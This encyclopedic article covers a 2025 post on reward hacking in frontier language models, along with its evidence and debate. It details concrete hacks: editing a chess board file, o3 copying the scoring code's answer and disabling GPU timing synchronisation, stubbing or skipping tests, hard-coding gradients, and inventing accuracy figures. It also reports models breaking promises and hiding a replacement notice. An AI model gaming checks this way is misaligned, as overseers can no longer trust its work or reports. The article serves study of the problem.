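# "Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs" (2025): the post, its evidence and its reception

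## What the post claimed and what it meant by reward hacking

Machine learning researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an AI system scores well on the measure its makers chose but does badly at what they wanted it to measure. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* is an essay about this problem in large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian published it in late April 2025, under the name Kei, on LessWrong, a discussion site where much informal AI safety research appears, and on the Alignment Forum, its more specialised sister site. An audio version is dated 25 April.

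The post's author, Nishimura-Gasparian, had studied reward hacking before. A year earlier, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) reported experiments in which language models that learned to exploit flawed supervision in training also exploited it in unfamiliar settings. Nishimura-Gasparian has since joined the monitorability team at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and that supplied some of the post's evidence.

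Nishimura-Gasparian's central claim in the post was that older AI systems stumbled on ways to cheat, whereas recent ones often work out how they will be graded and then cheat on purpose.

### Graders, goals and proxies

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting its numerical parameters until it continues human writing well. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, they give the model a task, such as a programming exercise, and let it produce many attempts. A grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or a short program that runs the submitted code against some tests. If a bad solution scores well, RL strengthens the habits that produced it, just as it would for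 a good solution. NIST, the US government's standards institute, therefore says developers must design tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, have gone through a great deal of RL. They write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers use RL to make that writing useful, mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its ordinary model, V3. People can read the chain of thought, and some of the evidence about whether a model cheated knowingly comes from it.

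Nishimura-Gasparian's post defines reward hacking in a footnote. Most tasks have a goal, which is what people want the model to do, and a proxy, which is a literal way of judging how well the model did it. Reward hacking occurs when a model's actions do well on the proxy but poorly on the goal.

Suppose the goal is a function that sorts any list of numbers into ascending order, and the proxy is a set of three fixed tests. A model could submit this:

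```python
def sort(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
    if xs == [5, 4]:    return [4, 5]
    if xs == [7, 1, 7]: return [1, 7, 7]
    return xs
```

It passes all three tests, but given the list [2, 1], it returns [2, 1]. Programmers call it special-casing when code recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. An honest attempt with a small bug that drops repeated numbers would sort every list without repeats correctly, but it would fail the third test and score two out of three. The grader therefore ranks the special-cased code higher, and training on these tests would push the model towards special-casing.

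Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. For two ways of behaving, π and π′, the condition is that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π),

where J stands for the expected score. The three sorting tests violate it. Going from the buggy function to the stored answers raises the proxy score from two thirds to one, while the share of lists that come out sorted collapses.

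Neither definition includes intent. A program that reached the three stored answers by blind trial and error would count as a reward hacker, and so would a model that first wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to fake the result. So "deliberate" in the post's title is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### The boat that circled for points

For years the standard examples of reward hacking were accidents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells several that DeepMind researchers had collected. The best known is a boat in a racing game that speeds in circles picking up power-ups instead of completing the course. In another, a simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk exploits a bug in the simulator to scoot along the ground.

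An agent like this starts with more or less random moves. Some happen to hit power-ups, which earn points, so training makes those moves more frequent until the agent circles instead of racing.

Such an agent could hardly have known that it was cheating. It had only the state of the game and its points as feedback. Its designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the agent had no language in which anyone could have told it so. The same is true of another case in Rogero's review that looks more like fraud, in which a digital claw hovered in front of a ball and a human observer thought it had grasped the ball. The claw's controller needed no concept of an observer, because training reinforced the positions that won approval.

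An LLM's prompt usually states the goal in words, and sometimes the LLM can also read the grader. In one of the METR tasks that the post describes, the model could see the scoring code. An LLM has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about tests, loopholes and cheating. So one can at least ask whether an LLM knows that it is departing from what the user wanted, a question that made no sense for the boat.

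### The argument

The post is mainly a collection of reward hacking cases, with two hypotheses and an appeal. Its argument is roughly the following chain of premises.

1. Recent reward hacks are elaborate. Older ones were either simple or took a long time to learn, whereas a current model may carry out a plan of several steps.
2. Models cheat on purpose. They "often reason about how they are evaluated" and take actions they should not take in order to score well.
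3. This happens in released products, available to hundreds of millions of people, as well as during development.
4. Heavy RL is one cause. Nearly all the examples come from models that had a lot of it. RL may instil general traits, such as persistence, a readiness to try long shots when nothing better is left, and perhaps attention to how the work will be judged. It may also reward cheating directly, on whatever fraction of training tasks has a faulty grader, and the habit may then carry over to new tasks.
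5. Greater capability is another cause. Many of the hacks would have been too hard for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them.
6. Companies are expanding RL and training models for longer, more independent work, so reward hacking will probably become more common.
7. More AI safety researchers should therefore work on it.

A collection of cases can show that elaborate hacks exist and that some reach the public. It is weaker evidence that the hacks are deliberate, because judging that also requires knowing what the model thought the user wanted. It is weaker still as evidence that reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate, because the post gives only one frequency, for o3 on METR's tests, and otherwise suggests a trend by comparing new anecdotes with old ones.

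In the post, Nishimura-Gasparian describes their own early checks only as consistent with an effect of RL, and calls for quantitative comparisons between reasoning models and the models they were trained from. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner later ran that comparison in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

The post's forecast relies more on the RL explanation than on the capability explanation. The post leaves open whether a model that can already carry out difficult hacks would cheat more as it became more capable, or less because it could solve the task honestly. But if RL itself causes models to cheat, more RL should lead to more cheating unless developers find a remedy.

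### Was it reward hacking at all?

In the same month, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objected to how people were using the term "reward hacking" in his comment thread, *steve2152's Shortform*. He was responding to general discussion of o3 rather than this post in particular, but his objection applies to both. Traditionally, reward hacking means getting a high RL reward by a strategy that whoever set up the reward did not want. The examples circulating online came from people using the finished product. A finished product receives no RL reward, so o3 would not be hacking one if it edited a customer's tests instead of fixing the code.

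Byrnes granted that o3 might have got some training questions right by lying and cheating, which would have been reward hacking in the proper sense. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had. It was also possible that OpenAI's graders were cheat-proof and that training against them had still pushed the model to pursue results ruthlessly, which led it to cheat once customers were using it. The behaviour is equally bad either way, but calling it reward hacking assumes the first explanation.

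*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, developed this complaint into two definitions. Task gaming is cheating on a task given in the model's prompt, regardless of what in training produced the habit. Misspecified-reward exploitation is behaviour that the developers did not want but that a flawed training reward reinforced. One can recognise task gaming from what the model did, but establishing misspecified-reward exploitation also requires knowing the reward function used in training.

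A flawed reward and task gaming can each occur without the other. Rogero recounts that in 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models learned to mention them, and their outputs were used to train later models. The reward was flawed, but the models were not gaming a task, because nobody had set one on which mentioning goblins would be cheating.

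*Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites an example of the reverse. In January 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted a result showing that training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it start to hack, even though no grader has rewarded it for doing so.

The post's own cases sort as follows, with three others for comparison.

| Case | Cheating on a task in the prompt? | Reinforced by a flawed training reward? |
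|---|---|---|
| o1-preview tampers with a chess game | Yes | Not known |
| o1-preview fakes the fine-tuning of a model | Yes | Not known |
| o3 copies the answer it should compute | Yes | Not known |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cases tests | Yes | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model in training stubs out files to pass tests | Yes | Yes |
| A model trained on documents about reward hacking | Yes | No |
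| ChatGPT's goblins | No | Yes |
| The circling boat | No | Yes |

Every case the post summarises is task gaming, and for all but two of them outsiders have no view of the training. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in the thread that Anthropic itself attributes Claude's special-casing to reward hacking during RL. Byrnes then became much more sympathetic to the idea that o3 cheats because cheating was rewarded in training, but still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked" a programming problem.

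Nishimura-Gasparian's reply in that thread was partly about usage. OpenAI had described o1-preview as reward hacking when it solved a security exercise in an unintended way during an evaluation, and Anthropic had used the term similarly when describing its own tests. About five weeks later, METR used it the same way in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), though it conceded in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR took the cheating there as a sign that models had learned to cheat in training. That may well be right, but test results alone cannot establish it. By October 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of the technical literature, was dividing reward hacking into a training-stage kind and an inference-stage kind, where "inference" means running a finished model.

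There was also a good argument from convenience. Suppose you build a practice environment for a friend's training run, the scoring rule turns out to be faulty, and a model scores well by doing something you did not want. Nishimura-Gasparian suggested that it would be strange to have to ask the friend whether the score had fed back into training before you could name what the model had done.

That argument supports using the term broadly wherever there is an evaluation, but it is weaker for everyday use of a product, where often nothing is being scored. Byrnes illustrated the problem with a hypothetical customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat", after which o3 deletes the tests. The model has then violated the letter of the request as well as its spirit. Nishimura-Gasparian accepted that the proxy is unclear in such cases and that the term fits them poorly, which makes the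 post's claim about released products less secure than its claims about tests.

Rauno Arike proposed using "reward hacking" only for training and "specification gaming" for the wider class. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to this usage in 2026. They define specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that developers or users did not intend, and they note that "reward hacking" has both a narrow and a wide sense.

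The choice of words matters mostly because it affects the remedy. If flawed rewards cause the cheating, developers should fix their graders. But if sound rewards can also cause it, by making models too persistent to admit defeat, even perfect graders would not be enough, and developers would have to work on the disposition itself. Despite what its title suggests, the post left open whether RL teaches models to hack even when every reward signal is correct, and listed this among its questions for other researchers.

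## The cases the post collected

The post supports its premise that recent reward hacks are elaborate with six main incidents from late 2024 and early 2025, and links to a few more. "Sophisticated" in the title could mean that a hack takes many steps, or that it depends on an accurate understanding of how the grader works. It could also mean that the model was persistent, either turning to the hack after honest attempts failed or repeatedly repairing one that did not work at first. These qualities do not always occur together. A hack that edits twenty files can be routine work that takes less understanding of the grader than a one-line exploit.

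### Winning at chess by moving the pieces

Palisade Research, which studies and campaigns about dangerous behaviour in AI agents, had seven language models play Black against Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can beat. The models worked in a Unix shell, a text interface for reading files and running programs, and made each move by running a script. Palisade also gave them a scratchpad for their reasoning, which it could read. The models succeeded only if they won, and none had a realistic chance of winning by playing fairly.

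In one game, o1-preview was losing and noted that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that held the position of the pieces to give itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned. According to The Decoder's coverage of Palisade's preliminary results, the file used a standard notation known as FEN, so the edit amounted to replacing one line of text. In other games, models swapped Stockfish for a dummy version. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) mentions another trick, getting help from Stockfish itself.

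Palisade ran hundreds of games with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. As TIME reported that month, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after the researchers gave them hints. OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, did not hack.

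The figures are uncertain. In preliminary tests o1-preview hacked more often, but Palisade left those runs out of the final study after the rate dropped. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the work, thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's guardrails in the meantime. He also thought the study underestimated R1's success, because heavy demand had made DeepSeek's service unstable and left the model less time to think. Palisade later revised the paper, and its abstract now gives R1 and o3, rather than R1 and o1-preview, as examples of models that often hack by default. So the finding does not depend on one version of one model, but no single percentage describes reasoning models in general.

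The hack is modest. It takes a few commands, and about five in six of o1-preview's attempts failed. But the model has to understand the set-up well enough to work out where the program stores the position and how the engine will respond to a hopeless one.

Critics of the study objected to the prompt. Palisade's instructions opened with "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine" and invited the model to look around before starting. A person given that wording, a shell and an unbeatable opponent might well conclude that nobody expected an ordinary game. Defenders replied that specification gaming always exploits this kind of ambiguity. The designers of the boat race also didn't specify what they wanted, and people give programming agents equally loose instructions, such as to keep working until the failing tests pass.

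The reply establishes reward hacking in the post's sense if Palisade's goal was a game of chess, but it does not show that the model knew it was doing something forbidden. The remark about winning fairly fits a model that decided to cheat as well as it fits one that read the instructions closely and found no rule against editing files. The wording of the instructions cannot fully explain the behavior, though, because GPT-4o received the same task and kept playing until someone gave it a hint.

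### Faster code that does no work

In four of the six main cases, the task was to make a program run faster without changing its output. A grader for this kind of task needs to check that the output is correct and measure the run time. In all of these cases except Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the model cheated by passing the output check with almost no computation.

METR asked o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. In METR's public version of the task, the score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, and a result counts only if the trained model's parameters are within a small distance of a reference model's. According to the post, o1-preview tried a few times to optimise the script and failed. It then rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the copy, in order to "simulate" fine-tuning. This exploited the distance rule, but an exact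 copy would also have met it, so the noise seems to have served only to make the copy look trained. The post describes only one run, but METR later saw o3 hack the same task in every run it generated.

The o3 case that the post describes at length is the most elaborate of the speed hacks. METR wanted a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernel had to compute prefix sums, the running totals of a list of numbers. The scoring code, which o3 could read, ran METR's baseline solution on random test cases, ran o3's kernel on the same cases, checked that the outputs matched, and timed o3's kernel.

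o3 did not begin by trying to write a better kernel. It immediately wrote code that fetched the baseline's output while the scoring code was running and returned it as its own, and in a comment it called this a "cheating route". The code crashed because of a type error. o3 fixed the error, kept refining the solution, and eventually tampered with the time measurement, which let it record any duration it chose.

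A similar run that METR published in June 2025 shows the mechanism more clearly. In Python, a function can inspect the code that called it, including that code's variables. o3's kernel searched back through its callers until it found the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated. A program normally hands work to the GPU and carries on at once, so an accurate timer has to synchronise, which means waiting for the GPU to finish. The kernel also disabled synchronisation, so the timer stopped almost immediately.

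These hacks have several steps, each of which depends on a detail of the grader. In the run the post describes, o3 started with the cheat and kept trying to make it work, which suggests that models don't cheat only as a last resort.

METR also measured how often o3 attempted reward hacking. In a report listed under 16 April 2025 in its *Evaluation reports*, it found some attempt in between 1% and 2% of o3's runs across two test suites, HCAST (general autonomous software work) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). OpenAI, summarising METR's results in its o3 system card, put the share at roughly 1% and added that o3 had successfully tampered with the kernel task's scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

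The average combines very different rates on different benchmarks. In the figures METR gave in June for a pre-release version of o3, the model hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often. METR's main suggested explanation was that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to think of bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the cause is uncertain.

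The true rates are probably higher. On RE-Bench, METR looked for implausibly high scores. That does not work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's output and flag suspicious runs. People then reviewed the runs flagged by either method. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model, both caught the same two hacks, the Claude monitor alone caught another two, and the score check alone caught one.

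The Japanese company Sakana AI encountered the same kind of cheating without noticing it. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models propose GPU kernels and an evolutionary search selects and improves them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana used models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, R1 and o1-preview, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard code.

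Sakana's evaluation script first ran the original kernel, then the optimised one, and compared their outputs. The original kernel left the correct answer in a block of GPU memory. In one hack, the "optimised" kernel reused that block as its output and computed nothing, so the answer was still there when the script checked it. Outside researchers found this after Sakana released the system and its kernels. Sakana conceded that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports.

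Although this hack takes a paragraph to explain, the kernel computes nothing. A search that generates many candidates and keeps the fastest could find such a kernel by luck, even if no model understood the grader. In that respect it is closer to the circling boat than to o3's kernel, and it adds little support to the claim that hacks have become deliberate.

### Passing tests without writing the program

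*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes cheating observed during a real training run at OpenAI. The model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, received software projects with missing or broken functions. It was rewarded for making all of a project's unit tests pass, which are short programs that each check one piece of the code.

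In the run the post summarises, the model hit an error from pandas, a library for handling tables of data. It wrote a stub, an imitation library with just enough in it for the tests to pass. It then deleted and stubbed 19 other files until every test passed. This hack touches more files than any other in the collection, but it mostly repeats one simple step. The model was more ingenious in other runs. In one, it found a compiled copy of the reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake, decompiled it and copied the code. In another, it wrote a program that read the test file while the tests were running and returned the expected values. Baker and colleagues could not say exactly why it chose such a complicated method.

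The hacks that disrupted training most were much simpler. One called `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run but still counted as a pass because of a bug in OpenAI's set-up. The other raised `SkipTest`, which makes the testing software skip a test. Each takes about a line of code and works on almost any task, so once the model had discovered it, training reinforced it until it affected nearly every environment. OpenAI's staff then fixed the bugs, and the rate of hacking fell quickly. A hack's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters in training, since a simple hack that works on almost any task earns far more reward than a sophisticated one that fits a single project.

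Baker and colleagues caught these hacks by using an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor the new model's chain of thought and actions during training. GPT-4o detected 95% of instances of the two widespread hacks, compared with 60% when it was given only the actions. It flagged the `SkipTest` trick before the researchers had noticed it. The researchers also say that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as OpenAI scaled up RL, but they call this anecdotal and give no measurements.

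Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a related problem in programming tasks. The model would usually try several general solutions, running the tests and debugging when they failed. After repeated failures it sometimes special-cased the tests, or changed them to match its code. It often labelled the special cases in comments. Anthropic's user testing missed the behaviour, which was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic reduced it before release without eliminating it. The system card gives no rate for programming tasks, but a separate check of 9,833 conversations on varied prompts found no reward hacking.

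In one run from Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude hacked a test when it already had a legitimate solution that passed, which does not fit the picture of a model calculating how to get the best score. Anthropic gave Claude a C++ program that trains a model and asked it to make the program faster on particular hardware. Claude achieved a sevenfold speedup by legitimate means, compared with a human's fourfold speedup, and all the tests passed. It then tried further changes, which broke tests of the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter. Instead of going back to the sevenfold version, Claude added code that recognised the test from the dimensions of its input and overwrote the faulty gradients with the expected values, under a comment beginning "SPECIAL HACK".

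Anthropic reports about 20 seconds per iteration for the original, honest program and about 82.5 seconds for the final one, so unless these figures measure different things, Claude made the program slower. A model that was simply maximising its score would have kept its earlier work. Claude's behaviour looks more like a habit triggered by failing tests. Claude kept trying after it failed and knew about the test, but judged rather poorly how much the cheat would help.

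### Reports from ordinary use

The post says that sophisticated hacks also occur in released products, but its direct evidence is thin, and none of its six main cases shows a customer's work going wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian had seen many people on X complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, regularly reward hacked. Another user described the tool failing to get a function right and repeatedly hard-coding its outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 cheated to win a race through Wikipedia.

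These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the sessions in which the models didn't reward hack. The Claude Code reports deserve more weight than the others because Anthropic had seen the same special-casing in similar tools. METR got similar results from the released o3 and the earlier version, so the o3 that customers use probably cheats on tasks like METR's, but these results don't show how often it cheats in everyday work.

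### Rates, single runs and selection

The cases differ a good deal in what they reveal about frequency.

| Case | Setting | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, o1-preview | Outside test | Tried in 37% of games, succeeded in 6% |
| Chess, R1 | Outside test | Tried in 11%, never succeeded |
| Faked fine-tuning, o1-preview | Outside test | One run described |
| GPU kernel, o3 | Outside test before release | Scoring tampered with in 5 of 24 runs |
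| All HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, o3 | Outside test before release | Some attempt in 1 to 2% of runs |
| `exit(0)` and `SkipTest`, OpenAI model | Training | Nearly every environment, until fixed |
| Stubbed pandas library, OpenAI model | Training | One run |
| Hard-coded gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Developer's test | One run |
| Special-casing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Training and developer's tests | "Occasionally"; no rate |
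| Reused memory, Sakana's system | Developer's test, found after release | "A number of cases" |
| Claude Code | Ordinary use | Anecdotes |
| Wikipedia race | Public experiment | Anecdote |

Nishimura-Gasparian picked these cases because they were striking, so they make the typical hack look more elaborate than it probably is. The widespread hacks in OpenAI's training run, for example, would hardly have stood out. Detection biases the collection in the opposite direction, because reviewers are most likely to miss hacks that produce believable scores and have no comments revealing them. The size of each bias is unknown, so the collection cannot show how sophisticated the average hack is.

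The post acknowledges that some of its material is borderline. It links to reports of clever exploits in capture-the-flag contests, where the task is to break into computer systems, but notes that these contests allow tactics that would be unacceptable elsewhere. It also links to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, but says most of those results are not reward hacking because Apollo strongly pushed the models to reach their goals by any means.

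Almost all the cases are programming tasks, and even the chess models cheated by running commands and editing files. Nishimura-Gasparian suspected that developers had given reasoning models more RL in programming than in nearly any other field, but acknowledged that models might be cheating in many other settings without anyone discussing it. Nishimura-Gasparian had also seen many examples from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but fewer from Google's Gemini, and could not tell whether Gemini cheated less or fewer people had tested it in the right settings.

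## Whether the cheating is deliberate, and whether training produces it

Calling a hack deliberate can mean that the model knew the user would not want it, or that the model did it to raise its score. Either can be true without the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled its hard-coded gradients a hack, so it apparently knew what it was doing, but it gave up a better honest program for them, so the score may not have been its motive. A model could also pursue a high score while sincerely believing that this was all the user wanted.

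### Whether the models know

Whether the cheating is deliberate depends on the task, even for a single model. In a study published in June 2025, METR asked o3 after one hack whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hack was what the user had intended.

An answer given afterwards is also weak evidence of what the model considered when it acted, because the question draws attention to the user's intention. METR's other test avoids this problem by raising the matter beforehand. The task was to speed up a fine-tuning script, the same task on which o1-preview had faked the training. METR added a sentence to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each version, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack.

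| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a planned hack |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Use the intended methods | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research | 14 of 20 (70%) |

These samples are too small to rank the prompts. The 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20, and about 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20. Even a gap as wide as 19 to 14 would occur about 9% of the time if the wording made no difference. But the samples are large enough to show that asking o3 not to cheat did not solve the problem. METR thought the research framing was contrived enough for o3 to see through it, so that row is weak evidence of what o3 would do if the stakes were real.

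This task was an extreme case. METR's pooled figure is much lower, at 1 to 2%, which is consistent with its separate rates for HCAST and RE-Bench if only about 1 to 4% of the pooled runs came from RE-Bench.

When a model hacks after reading "do not cheat", it may be ignoring the instruction, or it may not count what it is doing as cheating. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate set of tests from 2025, suggests that both happen. On a simplified version of the same METR task, o3 hacked in 98% of runs with the basic prompt. It also hacked in almost all runs under every other wording except one that named copying the reference solution as an example of cheating. But on Palisade's chess task, a plain "Please don't cheat" cut o3's hacking from 72% of games to 12%. So o3 responds to a prohibition that obviously covers the act, and it probably did some of the original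 chess cheating because it treated the lack of a rule as permission.

Ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. METR also gives its tasks to human experts, who earn more money for a higher score, and it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. (People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally seen that.)

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a less damning result a year later. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any step outside those rules or the task's scope as cheating. When asked afterwards, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules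 allowed it, and AISI thinks some of them may genuinely have misunderstood.

That would not be surprising on tasks where the model's job is to break into systems. But a model that knew it was cheating and lied about it would give the same answer, so a low rate of confession does not show that the models were unaware. AISI also read the models' chains of thought. Many did not discuss the cheating, but in some cases a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. These cases are better evidence of knowledge than any interview, because the model considered the question before it acted.

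Thaman (2026) studied written reasoning more systematically in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The benchmark gives a model a sandboxed computer and multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that each have an honest solution and some shortcuts. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of hacks came with an explicit rationale. Most of these rationales presented the shortcut as ordinary good sense. In one case, the grader's list of answers was in a metadata folder next to the log files, and the model wrote that checking the folder first would be more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes.

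A rationale like that shows that the model chose the shortcut, but not that it thought the shortcut was wrong. Many human analysts would also have opened the folder. Another run is harder to excuse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Its reasoning described this as putting a valid submission first "given time constraints", which shows that it knew the figures were made up, whatever it believed about the rules.

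### Whether the score is the motive

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that cheating of this kind does not show that models pursue reward. Turner restated the argument in the discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, writing that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but that this does not guarantee that the trained model will have reward as its goal. Another commenter compared training to evolution, which selected human genes that spread themselves without making people try to have as many children as possible.

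Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution to a task from pursuing the reward signal itself. A model that pursued the signal would rather leave a task undone and get a high reward than finish it and get none. Nearly all the known cases are unintended solutions, such as code that returns stored answers. Even a chain of thought that mentions reward is weak evidence that the model is pursuing it, since the model may mean "doing well" or may be repeating what people have written about AI. o3's tampering with METR's timer comes closer to pursuing a number for its own sake, but the task, taken literally, was to achieve a low recorded time.

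Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test part of this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards cause its behaviour. Normally one cannot observe this, because a model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to help the user do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. So the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two conflict:

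1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one harmless habit of Python style and another party prefers the alternative. For example, the grader might favour list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. A second collection swapped the two preferences.
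2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the first collection and another copy on the second. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership liked, never what AI models do, so that the model could not simply imitate them.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, counted how often each used list comprehensions, and subtracted.

With G for the grader, D for the other party, f for the feature and ¬f for its alternative, the result is

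grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of answers that contain f. Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would score zero, and one that followed the leadership would score below zero. (For most comparisons the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, so that features which are already very common or very rare don't distort the result.)

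Højmark and colleagues did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because they expected that a model would disbelieve such an odd claim or take it for a test. They needed the second party because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. The measurement failed for this reason in early trials with a single party.

They checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points,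 against 33 for the unmodified model.

The main experiment used four snapshots from the RL run that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap grew from early snapshots to late ones, whether measured against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law that served as a control. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and inconsistent on the other two.

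The most striking results came from a version about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then could not finish its task without it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

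This is stronger evidence about motive than any chain of thought, because the two copies differ only in the beliefs that the researchers gave them. It does not refute Turner, because the definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that uses approval as a means to something else, and the experiment cannot distinguish them. These snapshots also lacked the safety training that the o3 used by customers had been through. Following the grader's taste is not the same as cheating, either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can hack from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about the grader.

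### Reinforcement learning or capability

The post's two explanations for the new hacks were RL and greater capability. Nishimura-Gasparian's 2024 experiments had already shown one way RL could teach a model to cheat. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on four sets of questions whose scoring favoured bad answers, such as agreeing with someone's mistaken belief. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled five answers to every question and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. On four other sets of questions, the model then gave the bad but rewarded answer 2.6 times as often as before training. It also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answers.

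Those experiments used graders that the researchers had made faulty on purpose. In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked whether the RL that companies actually use has the same effect. They built eight settings with an opportunity to cheat, three of which involve programming or a command line:

- In the two coding settings, one easy and one hard, a test expects a wrong answer, so only a wrong program can pass everything.
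- In data entry, one of the files that the model should summarise is empty, and the checking script accepts an invented summary.
- A customer service agent can withhold the link for rating its performance from angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it with a better one.
- A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong or unethical answer.

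They then ran four open models before and after RL for reasoning. Every model cheated more after RL, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for OLMo, whose "before" version had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two RL-trained models. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek's V3 to R1. Averaged across models, the cheating rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The mean increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

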